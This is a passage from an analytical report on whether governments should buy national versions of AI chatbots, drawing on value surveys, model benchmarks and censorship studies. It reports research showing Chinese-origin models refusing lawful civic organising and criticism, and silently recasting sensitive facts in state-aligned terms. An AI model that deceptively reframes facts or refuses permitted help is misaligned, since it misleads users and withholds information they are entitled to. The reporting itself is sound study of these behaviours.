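A ministry could reply that these limits are the values of a foreign company. OpenAI's documents support the complaint. In a statement on security for its country programme, OpenAI lists extending its technology leadership as its first guiding principle and promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI" as its second. The company also changes its rules often. Its *Model Release Notes* record revisions of the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and another followed in October 2026, all without a vote by any population outside the company.

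OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the Spec, and made changes where they disagreed. It also acknowledges that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI itself decided which results to adopt, as Anthropic had in its earlier experiment with American adults.

The best reply is that a limit can be justified even if the wrong body wrote it. More than 170 states have joined the Covenant, including Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, so a ban on secretly withholding court cases from residents is not just a Californian idea. The governments of the UAE and China can answer that they never ratified the treaty, but their residents did not make that decision.

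A limit that keeps information available also leaves a resident freer than a political line that removes it, even if foreigners wrote the limit. A resident who gets the full answer can still ask for her government's account, or read it elsewhere, if she prefers it. But if she gets only the recast answer, she may never learn that another account exists.

This reply doesn't justify letting OpenAI interpret the limits alone. OpenAI's red lines call human rights "paramount" but name no treaty and include no test for deciding when a government's restriction goes too far. The company could adopt the three tests in Article 19 and let an independent body hear disputes. A resident or a ministry could then base a case on a text that OpenAI did not write and cannot revise.

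## Whether official values match what the population values

Public opinion has little bearing on the fourth view, because a resident's right to information does not depend on how many of her neighbours want that information. It matters more for the other three. If a government's official values match its population's, the first view becomes much stronger, because even an unelected government could then be describing its people accurately. If the two differ, the ministry in the hypothetical monarchy is contradicting the people it claims to speak for, which would show why the second view requires a vote. The third view would also become stronger, since a ruler would be spending the people's money on a political line they reject.

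A match between official and popular values would not refute the second view, because officials can correctly guess what people value without being authorised to speak for them. But it would remove the most damaging charge against the first view, that officials are passing off their own preferences as the nation's.

### How much values differ within a country

A national version of a model assumes that the country has values of its own for the model to adopt. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) tested a similar assumption by pooling 558 studies that used the framework of Geert Hofstede, whose surveys shaped most later research on cultural values. The framework covers how readily people accept unequal power, whether they act as individuals or as members of a group, how far they put competition ahead of care, and how nervous uncertainty makes them. About 80%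 of the variation in these values was within countries rather than between them. The paper suggests that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free or oppressed societies than of the cultures of countries.

Other estimates vary with the method. Taras and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that put the share of variation between countries at 10–30%, and a re-analysis of Hofstede's own data in which country explained only 1–7% of the variation in answers to single survey questions. The low figures are partly due to the noise in single answers. The 20% figure may be too high for individuals, because the pooled data are sample averages, which hide disagreements within each sample. The study also treats the Arab countries as one region, so it can't show how Emiratis differ from Egyptians.

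Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar conclusion from three other datasets. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and the other two were representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, good relationships and competence. Only conformity values, which concern restraint and obedience to social expectations, looked like good candidates for a culture's shared meanings. This exception is useful to the monarchy's ministry, since respect for a ruler is closer to conformity than to competence, but it does not show that residents want the particular form of respect that the insult law enforces.

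People may agree on a value in the abstract and still disagree about what it requires. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* asked people for examples of particular values and found that, in most cases, the examples also varied more within countries than between them. Participants could usually match examples from another country to the right value.

The strongest evidence for real national differences in values comes from *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024), which analysed answers to the World Values Survey from 406,185 people in 76 countries. The survey has repeated many of its questions since 1981. Country averages moved apart on 27 of 40 items, most of all on tolerance of homosexuality, divorce, euthanasia and similar subjects. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people naming obedience as an important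 quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

For homosexuality, the standard deviation of country averages grew by 141%, so the variance, which is its square, grew almost sixfold. Some of this growth may come from changes in which countries took part, although Jackson and Medvedev ruled this out as an explanation for the overall trend. The divergence slowed in later years.

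They found that disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend. Countries whose citizens agree more with one another also tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Norway and China are examples, while India and South Africa are more divided at home and closer to the global average. A single set of national values would therefore represent Norway's population better than India's.

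### What a national average can achieve

Suppose that 15% of the variance in some value lies between countries, a figure within the 10–30% range. Write B for the variance between countries and W for the variance within them, with B = 15 and W = 85. A developer could set a model's values to the world average or to the average of each user's country. The mean squared distance between the model and its users would be:

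World average: B + W = 100

National average: W = 85

The national setting removes 15% of the squared error, and 85% remains. The typical distance from a user, which is the square root of these numbers, falls only from 10 to about 9.2. The gain is modest for every plausible share:

| Share of variance between countries | Squared error left by the national average | Fall in typical distance |
|---|---|---|
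| 5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 85% | 8% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% |
| 30% | 70% | 16% |

These figures are averages over all countries, so they understate the benefit for an unusual one. If a country's average is two standard deviations from the world's, the squared gap is 4 × 15 = 60. A world-average model has an error of 60 + 85 = 145 there, and the national setting cuts it to 85, a fall of 41%. A country at the world average gains nothing. A national version therefore helps most in a country whose people differ from the rest of the world and agree with one another. The remaining error of 85 can shrink only if the model adapts to individual users, for example by letting residents choose their own profiles.

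The calculation assumes that the government buys its population's average values. In practice it buys its own official values, which may differ from that average. Suppose that residents of the monarchy rate how severely the law should punish insults to the ruler, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very severely). Their average is 5, with a variance of 6. The global version of the model leans towards 3, and the official line is 9. The error is (5 − 3)² + 6 = 10 for the global version and (5 − 9)² + 6 = 22 for the official one. The foreign company's global version is therefore closer to the residents' views than their own government's version, even though nobody designed it for them. If the residents' average were 8, with the same variance, the official version would be closer, with an error of 7 against 31 for the global one.

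So supporting the first view requires evidence that national values exist and that the official line is closer to the population's values than the global version is. Even then, the calculation applies only to values, not to facts such as how many people the courts have jailed under the insult law.

### Who counts as the population

In the UAE, whether official values match the population's average values could depend on whether foreign residents are counted. An official estimate for 2010 put the population at 8.26 million, including about 948,000 citizens. Foreign nationals therefore made up 88.5% of residents, close to today's share.

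Suppose, using invented percentages, that 90% of citizens and 30% of foreign residents agree with the government on some question. With the 2010 proportions, 37% of all residents would agree. The government could truthfully claim overwhelming support among Emiratis, and a critic could correctly reply that most residents disagree.

One argument for counting only citizens is that they have no other country, while most foreign residents came for work and expect to leave. But foreign residents will use the same chatbot and are subject to the same speech laws. A sensible compromise would be to count only citizens on questions about what the country should become, and everyone on questions about what people living there need to know, such as the law on criticising the ruler.

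Citizens' votes are weak evidence of their values. Voters elect half of the Federal National Council, and the 2023 electoral roll listed about 400,000 people, well short of the number of citizens, though many of the rest are children. The council can discuss bills and question ministers, but it cannot block a law. Political parties are illegal and candidates stand as individuals, so voters cannot choose between a party that supports the official line and one that opposes it. The unelected rulers of the seven emirates choose the president.

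None of this proves that Emiratis disagree with their government, but outsiders can't infer agreement from the country's political institutions. They partly can in Estonia, because a government there that strayed far from voters' views would expect to lose office.

### Whether national models know their own countries

Supporters of national models often claim that these models understand their users better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, using ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. They define "sovereign" models as those that domestic institutions developed with local data and presented as national alternatives to the dominant English-centred ones. They gave each model 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language, taken from naturalisation tests, school exams, civil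 service exams and similar sources. One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not among the main holidays of the Joseon dynasty.

The table compares the best-scoring home-grown model for each language with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For Norwegian, the closest thing to a home-grown model was a Swedish one built for the Nordic languages.

| Language | Home-grown or regional model | Score | GPT-4o's score |
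|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4% | 95.0% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on exams in its own language. This comparison is unfair to the Thai and Nordic models, which are far smaller than the leading ones. But both were adapted from Llama3-8B, an American model of the same size, which scored 47.1% in Thai and 62.4% in Norwegian. Neither beat Llama3-8B in its own language, so adaptation produced no measurable improvement on these exams.

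Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers to rate answers to questions about etiquette, taboos and food, without telling them which model had written each one. On a 1-to-5 scale for fit with local norms, GPT-4o scored 5.0 in Norwegian and the Nordic model scored 1.8. In Korean, GPT-4o scored 4.8 and HyperClovaX 4.3. HyperClovaX scored higher than GPT-4o, 4.7 to 4.3, when both continued a passage from a Korean novel.

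The study used only fifteen raters across six languages, and their agreement with one another was only fair to moderate. The researchers ran the main experiments before December 2024, and developers have since replaced most of these models. By the time they published, a newer Korean model had already overtaken HyperClovaX on the Korean questions. The results are better evidence against the general claim that a domestic model must know its country best than about any model now on sale. Chae and colleagues think national projects can still help speakers of languages the large companies neglect.

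The exams also measure knowledge rather than agreement. A model can know which festivals Koreans celebrate without sharing Koreans' views of them, or even describing those views fairly. A naturalisation test covers what a state wants new citizens to know. In the monarchy, the correct answer about the insult law might be that it safeguards national unity. A model with a perfect score would then have learned the official values, whether or not residents hold them.

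### Models' positions and governments' votes

A domestic company's model does not automatically reflect even its government's official values. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) gave four models the texts of 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted without unanimity between 1946 and 2025. Each model was told to support, oppose or abstain in one word, and not to assume that it represented any country. OpenAI's GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, Google's Gemini 88.5%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 77.8%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek 37.8%.

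A model that supports nearly everything will agree often with any government that does the same, and China supported 84.8%. Chupilkin therefore also used a method that political scientists developed for comparing states. It assumes that a voter's leaning on a resolution is:

Z = βθ + ε

Here θ is the voter's position on a single scale, β measures how sharply the resolution separates voters along that scale, and ε is random variation. Two cut-off points for each resolution turn Z into opposition, abstention or support. Resolutions that clearly divide states therefore affect the estimated positions more than those that nearly all states support.

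On this scale, all four models were further from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council in 2001–2025. The three American models were closest to Russia, and the Chinese model was closest to France. GPT-5's average distance was 0.25 from Russia and 2.41 from the United States. When measured by simple agreement instead, the American models were closest to China, so the choice of method affects which government a model appears to resemble. Both methods show a gap between the American models and the United States.

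These results do not show that GPT-5 has Russian values. In 2020 the Assembly voted 187 to 2 for a resolution on the right to food, which the United States opposed and all four models supported. Chupilkin suggests that models may respond to the widely shared aims in such texts, while governments vote on the whole text, including its provisions on trade or finance. The sample also favours support because it contains only resolutions that passed. Each model answered once, in English, and different wording or another language might have changed the results. The one-word format also does not measure refusals, which are more common when Chinese models face political questions.

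The study compares models with governments, and a government's UN votes may not reflect public opinion at home. Many Americans, for example, might support a right to food if a pollster asked them. Researchers could give a representative sample in each country short, balanced descriptions of the same resolutions, then measure how closely the public agrees with its government and with each model. If the public were closer to a foreign model than to its own government's vote, the government would have a weak claim to correct that model in the public's name.

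### Asking people whose values a chatbot should have

Surveys of values do not measure what people want from a chatbot, which can differ from the values they hold. A devout person may want a chatbot to explain a medical procedure without religious advice because she gets that advice from her priest. Someone who supports the insult law may still want to know what its critics argue, if only to answer them.

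OpenAI, Anthropic and the Swiss developers of Apertus came closer when they surveyed people about how a chatbot should behave. But people's agreement with a rule doesn't show who they think should make it. Most Swiss respondents wanted courteous answers, but they might have objected to the government defining courtesy. A better survey would cover language, customs, history and criticism of the government separately. For each, people could choose whether the company, the ministry, an elected body, a religious authority or the user should decide. Many would probably give different answers for different subjects, and would trust a ministry more to set spelling rules than to describe its own record.

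Survey answers are hard to interpret in a country that punishes criticism. If a pollster asks a resident of the monarchy whether the insult law is fair, answering "no" might itself break the law. Residents don't know who will see their answers, and foreign residents may also fear losing their visas. Some people will give the safe answer and others will decline to take part. Researchers can't correct for fear by a fixed amount, because they don't know how many people are afraid.

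A list experiment can reduce the problem. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the first group see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second group do the same with those four statements plus "the insult law is fair". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, the difference of 0.6 suggests that 60% think the law is fair. If 90% had said so when asked directly, about 30% of respondents would have said it without meaning it.

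This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, compared with about two for a direct question to all 2,000. Respondents also have to believe that nobody can trace their answers. A careful person may doubt that when a stranger arrives with a tablet, and may report a lower count to avoid seeming interested in politics.

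Even a sincere answer may depend on what the government has allowed people to hear. A resident who has never heard the arguments against the insult law may honestly call it fair. Her opinion deserves respect, but a ministry can't cite it as independent support for a chatbot that hides those arguments from her.

### A survey that would settle the question

The most informative study would show residents actual answers instead of asking about values in general. Researchers would put about 20 questions to both the national and global versions of a chatbot, some about customs and some about the government's conduct. They would show each respondent both unlabelled answers to a question and ask which one she would want a chatbot to give her. A random half of respondents would first learn what each answer leaves out. The sample would include enough citizens, foreign residents and members of minorities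 to report results for each group separately, and an organisation outside the government would hold the data.

If most people in every group chose the official answer even after learning what it omitted, and did so just as often when a list experiment hid their individual choices, the first view would have the evidence it lacks. If they chose it only when unaware of the omissions, its popularity would depend on concealment. If groups disagreed persistently, any single national answer would misrepresent some of them, and the case for recording the disagreement, as Beltoft and colleagues propose for Denmark, would be stronger.

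I would guess that national versions would do well on language and customs and badly on criticism of the government. Researchers could run the study in Estonia now, using the localised school pilot. In the monarchy, they might have to begin with emigrants, who can speak more freely but may have left because they disliked the government. Interviewing people inside the country could put them in danger, and no result about chatbots would justify that. The government could remove much of the danger by guaranteeing in law that nobody would be punished for their answers, and it would have little reason to refuse if it were sure that people agreed with it.

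## What models built under state requirements refuse and reframe

Until someone runs such a survey, the best evidence about official values comes from the models themselves. Researchers have tested how chatbots, mostly Chinese ones, answer when their developers are legally required to follow a government's values. The tests bear on whether these requirements make a model reflect a people's culture or protect that people's rulers, a question that matters to all four views.

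The two purposes would lead to different refusals. A model that reflects a culture of respect for authority might avoid jokes about the ruler in the hypothetical monarchy, but it should help residents organise a parade in his honour. If the requirements protect his hold on power, the model might also refuse to help with the parade, because even a supportive crowd could threaten him if he did not summon it.

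### Identical requests about different countries

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that can distinguish these. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two small open-weight models, one from each country. They gave each model 216 political requests from a fictional ordinary citizen about 18 policies, such as a pension reform.

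Every request came in three versions that differed only in the cities and the government named. The pension request mentioned Chengdu and Xi'an, Paris and Toulouse, or the invented towns of Ashford and Northgate. The invented towns tested whether models react to place names in general.

The requests also varied by whether the citizen supported or opposed the government's policy, and by whether they wanted to research and write something alone or to organise other people. The organising was always lawful and peaceful, and took the form of a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting. The table gives the share of English-language requests that the models refused.

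| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place | Organising others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese models refused 62 percentage points more often when a request concerned China than when the same request concerned a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain this, because a model that avoided petitions in general would have refused both requests.

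The American models were also more likely to refuse requests about China, although no Chinese regulator approves them. Their developers may worry about the safety of users who organise there, or the models may have learned from their training text that organising there is dangerous. So a model's sensitivity to China does not prove that a Chinese regulator ordered it. But the gap was almost three times as large in the Chinese models.

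### Organising and criticising

Research on Chinese social media in the 2010s found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together. Liu and colleagues found a similar priority in the four Chinese models:

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen acts alone | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
| Citizen organises others | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

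The refusal rate rose by 27.1 points on average when a request involved organising others, and by 15.0 points when it involved opposing the government. The models refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in the government's favour. That figure is an average over China, the foreign democracies and the invented places, so the rate for China alone is probably higher.

This result is hard to explain as culture, because a culture that honours the state would have no objection to a rally supporting it. A government concerned for its own security might object, because protest depends on people's expectations about who else will turn up. Residents of the monarchy who organised a parade for the ruler would afterwards know one another, have a list of phone numbers, and know that a crowd will come when they call, all of which they could later use to organise against him.

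The Chinese models were much less reluctant to help with organising that had no political content. For a library's charity book drive, for example, organising others raised refusals by only 8 points. The models were also far more willing to help with political activity abroad than with the same activity in China. Both results count against the cultural reading that Chinese culture dislikes public agitation of any kind, whichever side it favours. But the experiment can't rule out a narrower cultural reading, in which Chinese norms apply to conduct in Chengdu and not in Toulouse.

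Company caution is a more serious alternative explanation, since a developer that fears punishment has a reason to refuse more than the state requires. Many of these refusals may well arise this way. Regime security would still be the source of the pattern, because the developer fears what the state punishes.

The restrictions also go further than preventing people from organising would require. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests for solo criticism of the government. They could evidently distinguish this from mobilisation, because when the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled solo criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. (Doubao refused to classify some of the requests.) A government gains little from this extra strictness and may lose by it, because public criticism is one way rulers without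 elections find out about corrupt officials and failing policies.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising raised refusals by 29.2 points, almost the same amount as in English. The gap between China and foreign countries persisted but was about 42 points smaller, partly because the models often deflected instead of openly refusing. They sent the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified help in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how helpful the models were in Chinese.

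### The overall gap in refusals

Liu and colleagues asked models for help with political activity, while Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked for information, which is closer to what the resident of the monarchy wants. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media.

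When prompted in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60.23% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave more answers that lacked the key facts altogether, up to 22% for DeepSeek, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

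Pan and Xu considered explanations other than state regulation for the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap was much narrower on the 30 less sensitive questions, but it should have been just as wide there if the cause were weaker technology or customers with different tastes. Refusals rose when the question was in Chinese, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training text were the cause, the language of the question should have mattered most. This leaves the legal duty to restrict political content as a likely cause, though the study is observational and can't prove it.

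The timing also suggests that the 2023 Measures may have increased refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study based on a version released before they took effect. However, it also came out of a university, so its developers may have had other reasons for letting it answer.

A broader comparison by Liu and colleagues gave a less clear result. They matched 58 requests for help with political abuses, such as rigging an election, with 58 harmful but nonpolitical requests. The refusal gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger on the political requests. With only eight models, however, randomly assigning the national labels would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. The two papers are compatible, because any cautious developer might train a model to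 refuse to help rig an election, but few would train it to refuse a question about a Nobel laureate. "Chinese models refuse more" is therefore too crude a claim, and the kinds of requests they refuse are better evidence of what the restrictions are for.

### State-aligned framing in descriptions of pictures

Users can see a refusal, but silent recasting, as with the monarchy, is harder to notice. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar recasting in nine open-weight vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. Seven were Chinese, and the other two were Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, and a version of Meta's Llama.

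The researchers collected 200 images on subjects such as Hong Kong, Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests, and asked the models in Chinese and in English to describe them. In other trials they used altered images, or named the subject without showing it. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each of the 21,708 answers advanced the Chinese government's account of the subject. Answers that agreed with the government but were also faithful to the documented facts did not count.

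State-aligned framing appeared in 15.98% of the answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of those to English ones. About three-quarters of the framed answers replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one. A column of tanks in Beijing became a military parade, and a detention facility in Xinjiang became a vocational training centre. Software that searches for common refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the reframed answers.

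The models framed politically sensitive pictures far more often than tamer ones. The Chinese models framed 18.38% of their descriptions of sensitive pictures, compared with 3.54% for tamer images such as the standard portrait of Mao. For the other two models, the figures were 5.92% and 0.37%. If the Chinese models were just expressing a different culture, the difference between them and the other two should have been plainer on the tamer images. A better test would have included pictures of weddings, meals and festivals, where cultures differ and no government has much at stake.

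Four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models suggest that developers may be replacing one kind of restriction with the other:

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

One would expect this from a rule that penalises refusals as well as forbidden answers, as China's current technical standard does. But at least three of these models came out before that standard took effect. The models also differ in size, and the last has a different architecture. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Yang and colleagues present the pattern only as a description.

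The framing rates depend on a difficult judgement, and three human experts who labelled 200 of the answers agreed only moderately about framing. Claude flagged 44% of the answers that most of the experts had flagged, and 86% of Claude's flags matched theirs, so the true rates are probably higher. The gap between Chinese and other models is less certain. The Chinese models used state-aligned framing 3.2 times as often according to Claude's labels, but only 1.6 times as often according to those of either GPT-5.5 or the human experts. With only two non-Chinese models, the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared model with model.

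The evidence for an effect of language is much firmer. All nine models framed more answers in Chinese than in English. For the two non-Chinese models, from Mistral and Meta, the rate rose from 1.6% in English to 6.4% in Chinese. Beijing doesn't license those models, so its orders to developers cannot be the only reason that chatbots repeat its positions.

### State media in the training data

The most likely second route is through the text models learn from. Waight and colleagues traced it in six studies, beginning with about 730,000 state-coordinated Chinese news articles. The Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted most of them for newspapers, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

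The researchers then found long passages from these articles in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. Those 3.1 million documents are about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the subject. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked official websites would still take in most of this material.

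Companies do not publish their training data, but their models' output reveals some of it. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, so the ones they completed were probably in their training data.

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open-weight American model, extra training on Chinese documents. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles the retrained model denied this and called China a democracy. State-controlled news that the party had not scripted had a weaker effect, even though it covered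 similar subjects and dates. The effect also appeared in Japanese answers and, less strongly, in Korean ones; both languages share some written characters with Chinese. The size of the effect in commercial models is unknown, because adding articles in extra training at the end differs from mixing them in from the start.

Those models lean the same way. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language the question had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they picked that answer about half the time, as expected by chance. Other models showed the same lean on questions that people had asked online.

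In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues compared models' answers in English and in the local language for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. Where the government controlled the press, models tended to describe it more favourably in the local language. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable or the local one was more critical. This makes it less likely that the favourable answers simply reflect people writing more warmly about their own country, which should have shown up in both groups. The result is still a correlation, and unfree countries differ from free ones in many other ways.

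If the state controls most of what people write about the insult law, the global version that a resident of the monarchy uses may therefore already describe the law more favorably in her own language than in English.

### The languages where state media weighs most

Chinese has a great deal of text that the state did not write, but smaller languages have less to dilute the official account. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured this by extracting 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from two large collections of web pages used to train models. They define state media to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and record separately whether a government controls each outlet's content. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it.

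| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

A high share of state media is no danger to Norwegians, because their public broadcaster is independent. In Uyghur, about a tenth of all pages come from government-controlled outlets. But not all Uyghur state media is Chinese. Li and colleagues class every Chinese state outlet as controlled, so the two-fifths of Uyghur state media that is independent must come from other countries.

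Arabic is the most important language for the Gulf agreements. Many governments, including rivals such as Qatar and the UAE, run Arabic-language state media, so an answer in Arabic may reflect official accounts that contradict one another. The study of 37 countries can't show which government benefits, because no single country has 70% of the world's Arabic speakers.

For Chinese, Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own websites and found a state-media share of 0.2%. Waight and colleagues reported 1.64%, but they searched for copied text anywhere, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If official articles in other languages are also copied onto other sites, as they are in Chinese, the shares in the table are underestimates.

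State media can also reach a chatbot after training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. Li and colleagues tested the effect by giving four older models articles from state media and asking them, in the languages of the rival claimants, which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. When a model received only articles from the country whose language it was using, its answers tended to move towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest with articles the state published in English for foreign readers.

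When the models received articles from all the claimants, their answers were more consistent across languages but matched Wikipedia less often. A national version that searched mainly Emirati news might therefore favour the UAE's claim to Abu Musa even if nobody had changed the model. An audit of a national version needs to cover the sources it searches as well as its training and system prompt.

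### Limits of the Chinese evidence

Most of this evidence concerns China, which has an unusually large censorship system and commands its developers directly. A government that negotiates with a foreign company may ask for less, or get less than it asks for. Kimi's refusal to help with parades therefore doesn't show that the reported Emirati version would also refuse.

Even within China, the effect of the law is hard to isolate. Chinese developers follow different rules from American ones, but they also differ in their training text, designs and customers. Buyl and colleagues had the same problem because a model's region and its main language usually go together. Liu and colleagues avoid part of it by comparing each model with itself, so their experiment is the strongest evidence here that the restrictions follow the state's interests. But the experiment can't show whether the restrictions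 came from a regulation, a cautious manager or the training text.

The models tested also go out of date quickly. Pan and Xu tested models from 2023 and early 2025. Waight and colleagues also drew their main results from older models, though they repeated three of their six studies on the newest models available at publication.

### A paired audit of national and global versions

No one appears to have published an independent audit of a national version of a model that a government bought from a foreign company. The closest work is Chae and colleagues' exams for home-grown models, which tested factual knowledge about a country but didn't measure what the models omitted about its government.

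In the missing test, researchers would put the same questions to the national and global versions and compare the answers. Because the two versions share an underlying model, the comparison would avoid most of the differences in data and design that complicate the Chinese studies. The UAE would be a good place for the test because, according to Albergotti, the global version would remain available there alongside the national one.

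A thorough audit in the UAE would compare three products: the global version used abroad, the global version used inside the country, and the national version. Differences between the first two would mainly reflect local law, and the auditors could check whether OpenAI's promised notice appeared each time. Any further difference in the national version would come from the adaptation the government ordered.

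The questions should cover local customs as well as the government's conduct. Following Liu and colleagues, the auditors would ask each political question about the country itself, another country and an invented one, in both the local language and English. Before seeing any answers, they would list the facts a full answer needs. Raters who did not know which version had produced each answer would then record whether it was complete, was a refusal, omitted something openly, omitted something silently or recast the facts. Some raters should be nationals of the country, since they would recognise loaded words that a foreigner might miss.

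A national version might be worse at politics in general, perhaps because the extra training was clumsy. To separate that from protection of one government, the auditors could calculate:

Effect = (N_home − G_home) − (N_abroad − G_abroad)

N and G are the shares of answers in which the national and global versions silently omit a listed fact about politics at home or abroad. Suppose the national version omits a fact in 24% of answers about the purchasing government and the global version in 9%, while the figures for foreign governments are 10% and 8%. The gap between versions is 15 points for the purchasing government and 2 points for foreign ones, so the effect is 15 − 2 = 13 percentage points. A large effect, with little change on customs, would suggest that the government had bought a model that protects the government itself. If the versions differed mainly on customs, language and etiquette,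 the purchase would be much closer to cultural adaptation.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in silent omissions from 5% to 10%, auditors would need about 430 different questions about the home government, and more for the full calculation. Asking the same 20 questions repeatedly would show how consistent the answers were, but not whether the pattern extended to other subjects. The auditors should also test both versions on the same day.

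If only officials can use the national version, access is the main obstacle, because an official who ran the test without permission could be taking a serious risk. But OpenAI would have access to both versions of any model it adapted, so it could let an outside auditor run the test and publish the results without disclosing the contract.

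## Whether a national model changes beliefs, and whether citizens can avoid it

An audit could show that a national version describes the insult law more kindly than the global version does, but not that any resident of the hypothetical monarchy thinks better of the law as a result. Defenders of national models can argue that a slanted chatbot does little harm, and doesn't override citizens, if people ignore the slant or can easily ask another chatbot.

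This does not hold on the rights view, because a resident has a claim to the court cases whatever she would do with them. On the other three views, both questions matter. They are linked because people look for a second opinion when they doubt the first, so a slant that nobody notices is also hard to avoid.

### Chatbots with orders to persuade

Chatbots instructed to persuade can change political opinions, at least for a while. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with a control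 group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of features would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

A government could order most of the features that made a model persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect, which is more than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing. A basic instruction to persuade produced an effect of 8.3 points, and an instruction to argue with facts and evidence raised it to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A government that wanted a persuasive model would therefore not need a larger one or files on its citizens. However, when instructed to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

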